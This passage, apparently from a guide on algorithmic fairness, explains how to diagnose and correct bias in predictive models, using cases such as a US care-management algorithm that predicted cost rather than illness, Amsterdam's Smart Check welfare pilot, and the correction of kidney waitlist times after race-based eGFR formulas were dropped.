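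An average drop in accuracy can also hide a much larger drop in part of the population. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first test whether any sufficiently large group has lost more accuracy than a preset limit. If one has, they test whether a change in one or a few inputs could explain the loss.

They applied this to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. It was trained on data from patients at an academic hospital, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average at a hospital serving poorer patients. In a group that made up 42% of the second hospital's data, accuracy fell by 15.4%.

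The main suspected cause was the number of emergency department visits. Hospitals seemed to differ both in how often each value occurred and in how those values related to patients' risk, which can mean that the definition of an input has changed. The team checked how each hospital had extracted the data and found that the hospitals had counted these visits differently. Once the team corrected this, differences in the mix of cases no longer caused a significant loss in any large group.

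A developer who saw only the drop might have assumed that poorer patients were harder to predict and collected more data about them. But the method only identifies possible causes. It flags any input the test can't rule out as an explanation, so a small dataset may leave many inputs on the list. Someone still has to check how staff recorded and processed each one.

### Working back through the system

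Statistical methods can narrow the search, but the fault may lie at any stage between choosing what to predict and acting on the prediction. To isolate a stage, testers change it and keep everything else the same. This table works back from the decision:

| Stage | Possible fault | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Staff don't follow the output, or real inputs are worse than test inputs | Run saved inputs from real use through the model again, and compare its outputs with what staff did |
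| Threshold | One cut-off produces different error rates | Keep the scores and recalculate the errors at other thresholds |
| Training | The model relies on a shortcut or fits a small group badly | Change only the suspected cue, or train a separate model for the group on the same data |
| Features (inputs) | An input is missing or means something different | Compare it with a reference measurement, or add the missing input and retrain |
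| Data | The group is scarce, or its cases are unrepresentative | Vary only the group's share of the training data, and compare its cases with an outside source |
| Target | The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one | Compare groups with the same score on an independent measure, then change only the label and retrain |

Some experiments described earlier worked this way. Researchers isolated the effect of the data by varying only the share of women in a set of chest X-rays. Others changed only the skin tone of a face and could largely rule out skin tone as a suspected cue.

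The tests for use and threshold usually take the least work because they don't require a new model. But a negative test for one stage doesn't always rule out that stage as a cause. If a group is scarce in the training data and its main input is also badly measured, correcting either fault alone may barely change the result.

Some symptoms of a gap could come from more than one stage. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of healthcare. The problem may lie in the inputs, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has few such events on record. It may also lie in the target, if people who seek care more often are more likely to have a stroke diagnosed.

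A faulty target is especially serious because the tests for the other stages usually rely on the recorded outcome, so they can miss the error, as with the oximeter readings.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers offer care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so algorithms help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues investigated one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

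The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. It didn't use race. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for enrolment in its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors whether the patients would benefit from the programme.

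Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. This team had its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They could therefore compare Black and white patients with the same score, using both later costs and actual health:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
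| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, so a developer who broke its cost predictions down by race would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Measurements in their records showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

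The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but earlier research suggests several reasons for the difference, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. The study didn't establish how much each contributed. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would underestimate the needs of Black patients.

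To estimate the effect on admissions, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients near that threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing only the label

The team then tested the target directly. They trained three new models on the same patients with the same inputs and method, changing only what each model predicted. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores, among patients held back from training:

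| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Nothing else differed, so the label must have caused the change. Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients and identified more of the chronic conditions, but it captured less of the cost. An insurer that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer to predict cost, so choosing a label also means deciding what the programme is for.

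The 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model can only predict.

The researchers also tested the use stage by checking whether doctors made up for the algorithm's error, and found that they corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

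The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. However, the test used existing data, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients eventually got extra care.

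A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, because a condition appears in the records only after a diagnosis. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. When the researchers also counted people whose blood tests showed diabetes, they found that the model underestimated the risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race as an input didn't solve this. Group membership can help a model learn real differences in risk, but here it also helps the model learn which groups doctors underdiagnose.

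### Detecting and limiting label bias

A bad label can pass standard checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validity tests as a measure of need, since hospitals record it reliably and it seems a reasonable stand-in. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes tests for algorithms that learn from proxy labels. Discriminant validity, an idea from psychology, means that a measure of one thing should be distinguishable from a measure of something else. For example, an algorithm meant to find the sickest patients would be suspect if its scores were hardly distinguishable from a forecast of patients' bills.

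Decisions can also distort the outcomes that testers later use. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A patient whose high score leads to extra care may stay well, which makes the score look too high. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists both problems, selective labels and the effects of interventions, among those facing models that support decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the care programme on the health measures they used.

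A better label exists for some subjects but not others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that people could measure but usually don't, such as detailed health needs, from outcomes that nobody can observe directly, such as all the crimes a person has committed. A hospital can pay for blood tests or health assessments on a sample of patients. A court that uses a model trained on arrests has no equivalent test, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the model's errors will be hard to measure.

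Forcing a model to treat groups equally may not avoid the problem, because the calculations often use the same faulty label. In a simulation of biased loan records, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that fairness adjustments that relied on the recorded outcome failed. Leaving out group membership reduced the bias, because in the simulation membership was unrelated to true repayment and could only help the model learn the errors in the records.

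Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs may achieve little, because real data often contain other inputs that reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that added label bias to several datasets. The bias did the most harm where other inputs strongly revealed group membership. Where they revealed little, even the maximum label bias did not significantly widen the gap between groups. The care-management algorithm didn't use race, but past costs could carry the same inequality into its predictions.

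*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared two models trained to predict future medical costs. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic information, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. For every programme size tested, the smaller model found more patients with high medical needs and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, so a developer who judged the models by how well they predicted cost would probably have chosen the larger one.

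## Correcting the model or withdrawing it

A correction works only if it addresses the cause of the gap. Adding more Black patients' records to an algorithm that predicts cost instead of illness, for example, would only make it better at predicting cost. Most corrections also make something worse, often for people outside the group that benefits.

| Cause of the gap | Remedy | Possible cost to others |
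|---|---|---|
| The model predicts a proxy label | Train it to predict a better measure | People who scored highly on the old measure may lose their places |
| Too few examples from a place or group | Collect more and retrain | Little, apart from money and the burden on those who supply the data |
| Training favours the largest group | Give the worst-served group more weight | More errors for the largest group |
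| The outcome is rarer or more common locally | Recalibrate the probabilities | Underestimates for groups in which the outcome is unusually common |
| One threshold gives unequal error rates | Set the threshold locally | More false alarms or more missed cases, depending on its direction |
| The model is unsure about some cases | Refer them to people | Longer waits, and the reviewers' own mistakes |
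| Nothing else works, or the use is wrong in itself | Withdraw the model from that context | Everyone there returns to the old process |

Developers can combine remedies. Epic, an American software company, supplied several hundred hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that after outside investigators found flaws, Epic changed the model's inputs and target, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data.

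### Recalibrating to local prevalence

Under label shift, where only the frequency of the outcome differs, developers can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it:

corrected odds = model's odds × (local odds of the outcome ÷ odds in the training data)

Suppose half of the training cases were positive, but only 7% of local cases are. For a case that the model scores at 80%:

1. Convert the score to odds: 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4.
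2. Divide the local odds by the training odds: (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0.075.
3. Multiply the two: 4 × 0.075 = 0.30.
4. Convert the result back to a probability: 0.30 ÷ 1.30 = 23%.

| Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 56% | 9% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 95% | 59% |

Before the correction, an institution that acts at 50% would have flagged everyone with an original score of 50% or more. It now flags only those whose original score was at least 93%.

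The correction can still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose the outcome occurs in 4% of one local group and 12% of another. A person with an original score of 80% then has a true risk of about 14% in the first group and 35% in the second, but gets a corrected score of 23% in either group. An institution that acts at 30% would miss the person in the second group.

If the same inputs imply different risks in the new place, developers need data on local outcomes, not just the local prevalence, to re-estimate how the scores relate to actual risk.

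### Giving a group more weight

Reweighting makes some training cases count more than others. One common formula is:

weight = (group's share of cases × outcome's share of cases) ÷ share of cases with both

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past welfare investigations, inspectors found a problem in 240 of the 600 investigations of people with a Western nationality (40%) and in 280 of the 400 of other people (70%).

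| | Problem found: cases | Weight | Nothing found: cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 240 | 1.30 | 360 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western nationality | 280 | 0.74 | 120 | 1.60 |

With these weights, the problem rate is 52% in both groups, so a model gains less from inputs that only reveal nationality. This helps if inspectors judged one group more harshly, but if the groups really differed, the model would learn from incorrect rates.

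Developers can also train a model to reduce the error rate of whichever group has the highest one, instead of the average. The table shows two possible results for a model whose users are 90% group A and 10% group B:

| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 6.5% |
| More weight on B | 7% | 12% | 5 points | 7.5% |
| Levelled down | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% |

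Levelling down means closing a gap by making the results worse for the better-served group. In the last row, nobody in B is better off, but a developer who looked only at the gap would choose that model. Among 10,000 people, giving B more weight prevents 80 errors in B but causes 180 in A. That may be worthwhile if errors do more harm in B, but someone has to make that judgement openly, so developers should publish each group's results before and after a change.

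### Thresholds set by group

Separate thresholds can equalise error rates without retraining, but they may be illegal in the United States. American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex) from disparate impact (a neutral practice disproportionately harming a protected group, intentionally or not).

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 60, which lets through 50% of men and 35% of women. The women's approval rate is 70% of the men's, below the four-fifths (80%) that American regulators use as a rough warning sign of disparate impact. If the lender lowers the threshold to 55 for women, it reduces the disparate impact, but a woman who scores 57 now gets a loan and a man with the same score doesn't, purely because of sex. This exposes the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

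*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that legal scholars disagree about models that take race into account. Some consider them unlawful disparate treatment, while others accept them with safeguards. This disagreement stems from a dispute about whether the law should forbid any classification by race or should work to dismantle racial hierarchies, even if that requires considering race. A safer option is to look for another model that is equally accurate but has less unequal effects, and to apply one threshold to everyone. Chien and colleagues list better ways of finding such models among the field's main research needs.

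Setting a separate threshold for each hospital or camera usually raises fewer legal problems than setting one for each demographic group, since the threshold doesn't depend on who the person is. But if a hospital serves mostly one ethnic group, its threshold may have a similar effect to one set for that group.

### Referring uncertain cases

A model can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. If it refers everyone who scores between 20% and 80%, and 10% of group A but 35% of group B fall in that range, members of B will wait longer on average.

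Referral improves accuracy only if reviewers do better than the model on the cases referred to them. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites a study in which only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it, apparently because those judges used information the algorithm didn't have. An institution should therefore measure its reviewers' error rates by group, as well as the model's.

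### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these remedies on a model that screened applications for welfare. When a caseworker finds an application suspicious, investigators can demand the applicant's bank records, summon the person to a meeting or visit the home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and no bias against vulnerable groups, and it hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

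Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using a method that shows how each input affects the score. The 15 inputs included assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not sex, nationality, age or postal code. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, got the city to drop age and other inputs but still opposed the model. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

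The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Its figures for the original model show how the choice of metric affected the verdict:

| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
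| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

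The data scientists then reweighted the training cases by Western and non-Western nationality, in the directions shown in the example above. In a new test, the gap almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't measured. Lighthouse Reports overstates the mathematics when it describes such trade-offs as guaranteed. When a problem is more common in one group, an imperfect model can't equalise every error measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

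In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), an employee checked each flag before anyone opened a full investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on benefits.

The pilot failed on both of the city's main aims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

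Poor calibration probably explains the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applications. If 7% was the true rate, and applications worth investigating looked the same in both sets of data, an application at the model's threshold of 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. Raising the threshold could have fixed that.

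The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city had made no adjustment for sex. Chance may also have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, with 800 applicants of each sex, the 3.3-point difference would be within the margin of error of 3.6 points. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

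The project's manager wanted to test for about another 12 months, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's test had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. Stopping the pilot protected applicants from a model that was no better than the old process, but it didn't help the women and Dutch nationals whom caseworkers were already more likely to flag wrongly.

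### Testing again after every change

Amsterdam's correction helped the group it targeted and hurt parents, so a developer who retests only the targeted group can miss new harm. The same can happen with a routine update that raises average accuracy:

| | Cases | Old model correct | Errors fixed | New errors | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1,000 | 88.0% | 40 | 150 | 77.0% |
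| Everyone else | 9,000 | 90.2% | 460 | 150 | 93.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 90.0% | 500 | 300 | 92.0% |

The update raises overall accuracy by two points but lowers accuracy in the small group by 11. To find such losses, testers run both versions on the same cases and count, for each group, how many errors the update fixes and how many it introduces. In the small group, one version is right and the other wrong on 190 cases, and 150 of these are new errors. If the update had no real effect on the group's accuracy, about 95 would be new errors, and the number would rarely exceed 109 by chance.

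Staff should test a corrected model on new cases, because a correction tends to look better on the data that guided it. They should also retest the threshold, even if it hasn't changed, because an update can shift one group's scores more than another's. Running the new version for a while without acting on its results lets staff find problems before they affect anyone. Staff should record which version produced each decision so they can trace the people affected if a fault emerges later.

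### How organisations come to abandon a model

Amsterdam found the problem through its own tests. Elsewhere, outsiders have often had to force governments to act. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated government systems in Western countries that officials had paused, cancelled or banned. Officials halted half of them after they were in use, imposed advance bans or moratoriums on 18, and halted most of the rest after a pilot.

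Officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 cases, protest or criticism from civil society to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. The government's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to 13. Cases often involved several factors, so these figures don't show which was decisive.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded in at least one place. Typically, someone discovered the system or its harm, critics gathered evidence and publicised it, and the owner eventually responded. Media attention could speed this up. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for screening child welfare reports two weeks after a news story about it, although the project had been running for four years. Court cases took much longer. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more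 than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that cut care budgets.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than government systems, partly because their users knew that an algorithm was involved. An algorithm was also harder to remove if other processes depended on it. A vendor that lost one customer could keep selling to others. PredPol, which made software to predict where crimes would occur, changed its name to Geolitica after the Los Angeles police stopped using it.

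These studies rely on public cases, which overrepresent scandals. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) compared public and private cases. They found 91 abandoned systems in a database of AI incidents; ethical concerns contributed to 81 of these, and resource constraints to only four. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have abandoned. Technical or practical difficulties in development were a factor in 14, limited resources in nine and ethical concerns in only three.

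The survey had only 28 eligible respondents, so the exact proportions are unreliable, but it suggests that many systems are quietly withdrawn because they don't work well enough or cost too much. Someone who wants an institution to drop a biased model may have a better chance of succeeding if they also show that it is inaccurate or expensive. Few of the respondents' organisations had a formal process for deciding whether to stop using a system, which is a good reason to set performance limits before deployment.

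### What US settlements have required

Chien and colleagues examined 15 American legal actions over alleged algorithmic discrimination. In one, the Justice Department accused Meta of using race, sex and other characteristics to decide who saw housing advertisements on Facebook. Under a settlement announced in June 2022, Meta had to stop using protected characteristics to target these advertisements and develop a non-discriminatory alternative. For a company of Meta's size, these changes mattered far more than the $115,054 it also paid, which was the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

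The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to withdraw its face recognition system instead. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the software wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, especially if they were Black, Latino, Asian or female. The resulting settlement banned the company from using such technology for five years. A ban like this protects customers without requiring anyone to prove that a corrected model works, but it doesn't apply to the company's competitors.

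### Error rates and outcomes for people

Narayanan doubts that improving a model's statistics does much for the people it affects. Outcomes also depend on what staff do with the scores. After Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap did not come from the score being more biased than the judges, so an audit of the score alone would have missed it.

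Equal error rates also don't show that an institution should use the model at all. Narayanan points out that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but haven't, as far as he knows, let outsiders check whether the software predicts job performance. One such tool gave the same video interview a much higher score when someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could pass a bias audit while judging every applicant badly. In other cases, such as false accusations of welfare fraud, the main problem is that people have no way to appeal. Narayanan therefore wants researchers to study the whole organisation that makes a decision, including its goals, staff and appeals process.

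He still considers group testing useful for diagnosis, because a poor result on a fairness metric can be a sign that a system is discriminatory, but he doesn't think fairness metrics should be targets that a model must meet. He also accepts that public scrutiny has led to some real corrections, such as Meta's changes to its advertising system.

Others give testing a larger role. Johnson and colleagues found that large audits were highly effective at getting organisations to abandon algorithms, and that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended the sale or use of face recognition. Xiang (2024), who heads AI ethics at Sony, considers it vital to combine better data, changes to algorithms and rules about when to use AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* takes the term to mean ordinary fairness applied to the use of algorithms. On that view, a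 debate about fairness can already cover the whole decision.

Smart Check supports both sides. Without group testing, Amsterdam would not have known that the bias had reversed or that its caseworkers were biased too. But the Participation Council objected to the screening itself, and error rates could not have settled whether the city should treat every applicant as a possible suspect. A test that served both purposes would report each group's error rates, along with how many of its members were investigated, how long their payments were delayed, and how many won an appeal.

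## Reopening decisions already made

Correcting a model, or withdrawing it as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, changes only later decisions. If the old version led an institution to refuse people, fine them or place them too low on a list, those decisions stand unless the institution revisits them. After such reviews, Black patients on the American kidney transplant list regained waiting time, and Dutch parents and students received compensation.

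### The steps of a look-back

1. Stop the harm. The institution stops using the faulty model and suspends what follows from its decisions, such as debt collection. Otherwise the list of victims grows during the review.
2. Fix the dates and model versions. A fault that arrived with an update in March affects far fewer people than one that was there from the start.
3. Recover the inputs as they stood on the day of each decision. Today's income or blood test is no substitute.
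4. Re-score the cases with the corrected rule. It helps to run the old version first. If it doesn't reproduce the original decision, the inputs or the version are wrong.
5. List the cases in which the outcome changes. Some people will do worse under the corrected rule, so the institution should decide beforehand whether to leave decisions in their favour alone.
6. Contact the people affected, at current addresses and in a language they read.
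7. Remedy the decision and its consequences. A bank can offer a refused loan years later, but the applicant may have lost a house in the meantime.
8. Check the result. Reviewers examine a sample of the cases that did not change and count, group by group, who has received a remedy.

### A worked example

Suppose a benefits office used a faulty model to refuse 5,000 applications. The office still has the inputs for 4,000 of them, and the corrected model would approve 1,400 of those.

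| | Refusals | Approved by the corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs survive | 4,000 | 1,400 (35%) |
| Inputs lost | 1,000 | 350, at the same rate |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,750 |

The 350 is an estimate of how many people are missing from the list, and it doesn't identify any of them. It also depends on the lost files resembling the surviving ones. If the office deleted its oldest files and the model was worst in its first year, the rate among the deleted files might be 60%, or 600 people. Without any assumption, the office knows only that the total lies between 1,400 and 2,400.

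Demanding proof from all 1,000 would leave many of the 350 with nothing, because the office has lost the records they need. Paying all 1,000 would include about 650 people whom the corrected model would have refused again. The better choice depends on whether paying someone wrongly does more harm than failing to pay a victim.

The corrected model makes mistakes too. Suppose reviewers examine a random 200 of the 2,600 applications it would still refuse, and find that 10 of those applicants were entitled to the benefit. That 5% rate suggests about 130 wrong refusals in all, with a range of about 70 to 230 allowing for sampling error. Reviewers should also sample the 1,400 applications the corrected model would approve before counting them all as wrongly refused.

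### Outcomes that nobody observed

The corrected model is harder to check when the original decision prevented the outcome. This is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier, in which a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lends to.

Take a bank that approved 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, of whom 5,400 repaid. To know how often it refused people who would have repaid, it needs a figure it doesn't have:

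| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | Number | As a share of everyone who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 13% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 27% |
| 80% | 3,200 | 37% |

The bank's records are consistent with every row. Training a new model only on the 6,000 borrowers doesn't determine which row is correct, because loan officers may have refused the other applicants for reasons they didn't record.

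A bank can get evidence by approving a random sample of applicants who fall just below the threshold and seeing how many repay. The bank will lose money on some of these loans, and the approach helps future applicants more than past ones.

Another method is to compare strict and lenient staff, if the bank assigned applications to them at random. Suppose a strict officer approved 500 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 defaulted, and a lenient one approved 700 of 1,000, of whom 63 defaulted. The lenient officer's extra 200 approvals account for about 33 extra defaults, so about 167 of those people, or 84%, repaid. This assumes the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. The comparison gives no information about the 300 in each 1,000 whom both would have refused.

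Fraud investigators learn only about the people they check, so they can't tell how many others broke the rules. A model trained on past investigations may keep sending investigators to the same groups, and only random checks would show whether those groups break the rules more often.

The problem is much smaller when the right decision depends on a fact recorded at the time. For example, reviewers can use old records to check whether a patient's 2015 blood test met the criterion for a transplant list, without having to predict what would have happened.

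### The logs that EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help both the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it after sale.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers and users of high-risk systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties take effect with the Act's other high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed.

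An institution could comply with the Act and still be unable to carry out a look-back. Six months is short when the faults described below took years to uncover. Outside biometrics, the Act doesn't explicitly require logs to include the inputs to each decision, so a lender might have only a list of scores that nobody can recalculate. Even for biometrics, the minimum covers only inputs that produced a match, so the image of someone the system failed to recognise may be gone.

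To repeat a decision, reviewers need its date, the model version, the inputs, the score, the threshold and the final outcome. It also helps to know which employee made the final decision, because staff may have overruled the model. Data protection law limits how long an institution may keep these records, so the institution has to justify the period, for instance by citing the time people have to appeal.

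### The US kidney waiting list

In the United States, a national network allocates kidneys from dead donors, largely by how long each patient has waited. Patients can start accruing waiting time before dialysis once their kidney function falls to 20 or below on a standard scale. Doctors usually estimate kidney function by putting a blood test result into a formula, which gives the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate). For decades the formulas contained a race term that raised the eGFR of Black patients, on the claim that they had more muscle on average.

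Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that the term added 21% to a patient's result in one widely used formula, 16% in a later one and 8% in a version that used an additional blood marker. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 scored 21.8 under the first formula and 20.9 under the second, and did not qualify under either. Under the first formula, that patient would have qualified only once their unadjusted result fell to about 16.5.

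The national transplant network banned race-based formulas on 27 July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban covered new registrations and did nothing for Black patients already on the list. They kept the late starting dates that the old formulas had given them.

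A second order, in force from 5 January 2023, dealt with the past. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* sets out what every centre had to do by 3 January 2024:

- tell all its registered kidney candidates, of any race, about the change
- identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race term
- apply for the missing waiting time on their behalf
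- tell each candidate the result, and confirm to the network that the work was complete

The patients did not have to apply, but each correction required documents, usually an old test result that was above 20 with the race term and at or below 20 without it.

HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports the national results from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 people received a total of 51,061 years of extra waiting time, an average of 2.4 years each. The median was lower, at 1.7 years, because some patients gained far more than most.

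The order was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*. The study compared transplant rates before and after the order, by race and by whether patients were on dialysis. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after count, but another change at the same time could explain part of the increase.

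Moving one patient up a waiting list moves others down. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for other candidates, but they may still have received slightly fewer. About 31% of the candidates in the study were Black. If listings had the same racial split and the number of kidneys had stayed the same, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black listings would mean about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else, and a study can easily miss a change that small.

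The correction also reached only some Black patients. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold, who found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in about the first year, with large differences between centres. Some centres may have had more eligible patients, and others may have been better at finding old test results. Schold suspects that patients with better access to healthcare also had more results to find.

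Obayemi and colleagues followed the process at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The network had identified 274 Black patients there as candidates for extra time:

| What happened | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 | 40% |
| Centre had no qualifying test results | 104 | 38% |
| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9% |
| Had left the list | 26 | 9% |
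| Had died | 9 | 3% |

The 109 patients each gained between one month and 21 years of waiting time, and 27 of them had received a kidney by mid-July 2024. Two other centres had given such credit to 26% and 54% of their candidates.

Nobody knows how many of the 104 were entitled to more time. Some probably had suitable tests at an emergency department, a family doctor's practice or a commercial laboratory whose records the centre couldn't see. Others may not have been tested at the right time, because they learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Those who missed out were more likely to have only recent results from dialysis on file. Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients a guide to requesting older records and requiring centres to document what they did to help.

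The order also came too late for Black patients who had died waiting, and it didn't cover those whose doctors had never referred them because the formula made their kidneys look healthier than they were.

### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

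In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed whom the authority had selected for scrutiny and found that parents of foreign origin were overrepresented. It concluded that there was a presumption of discrimination, which means that in an individual complaint the government has to show that it did not discriminate. The analysis covered the authority's checks as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from officials' own choices.

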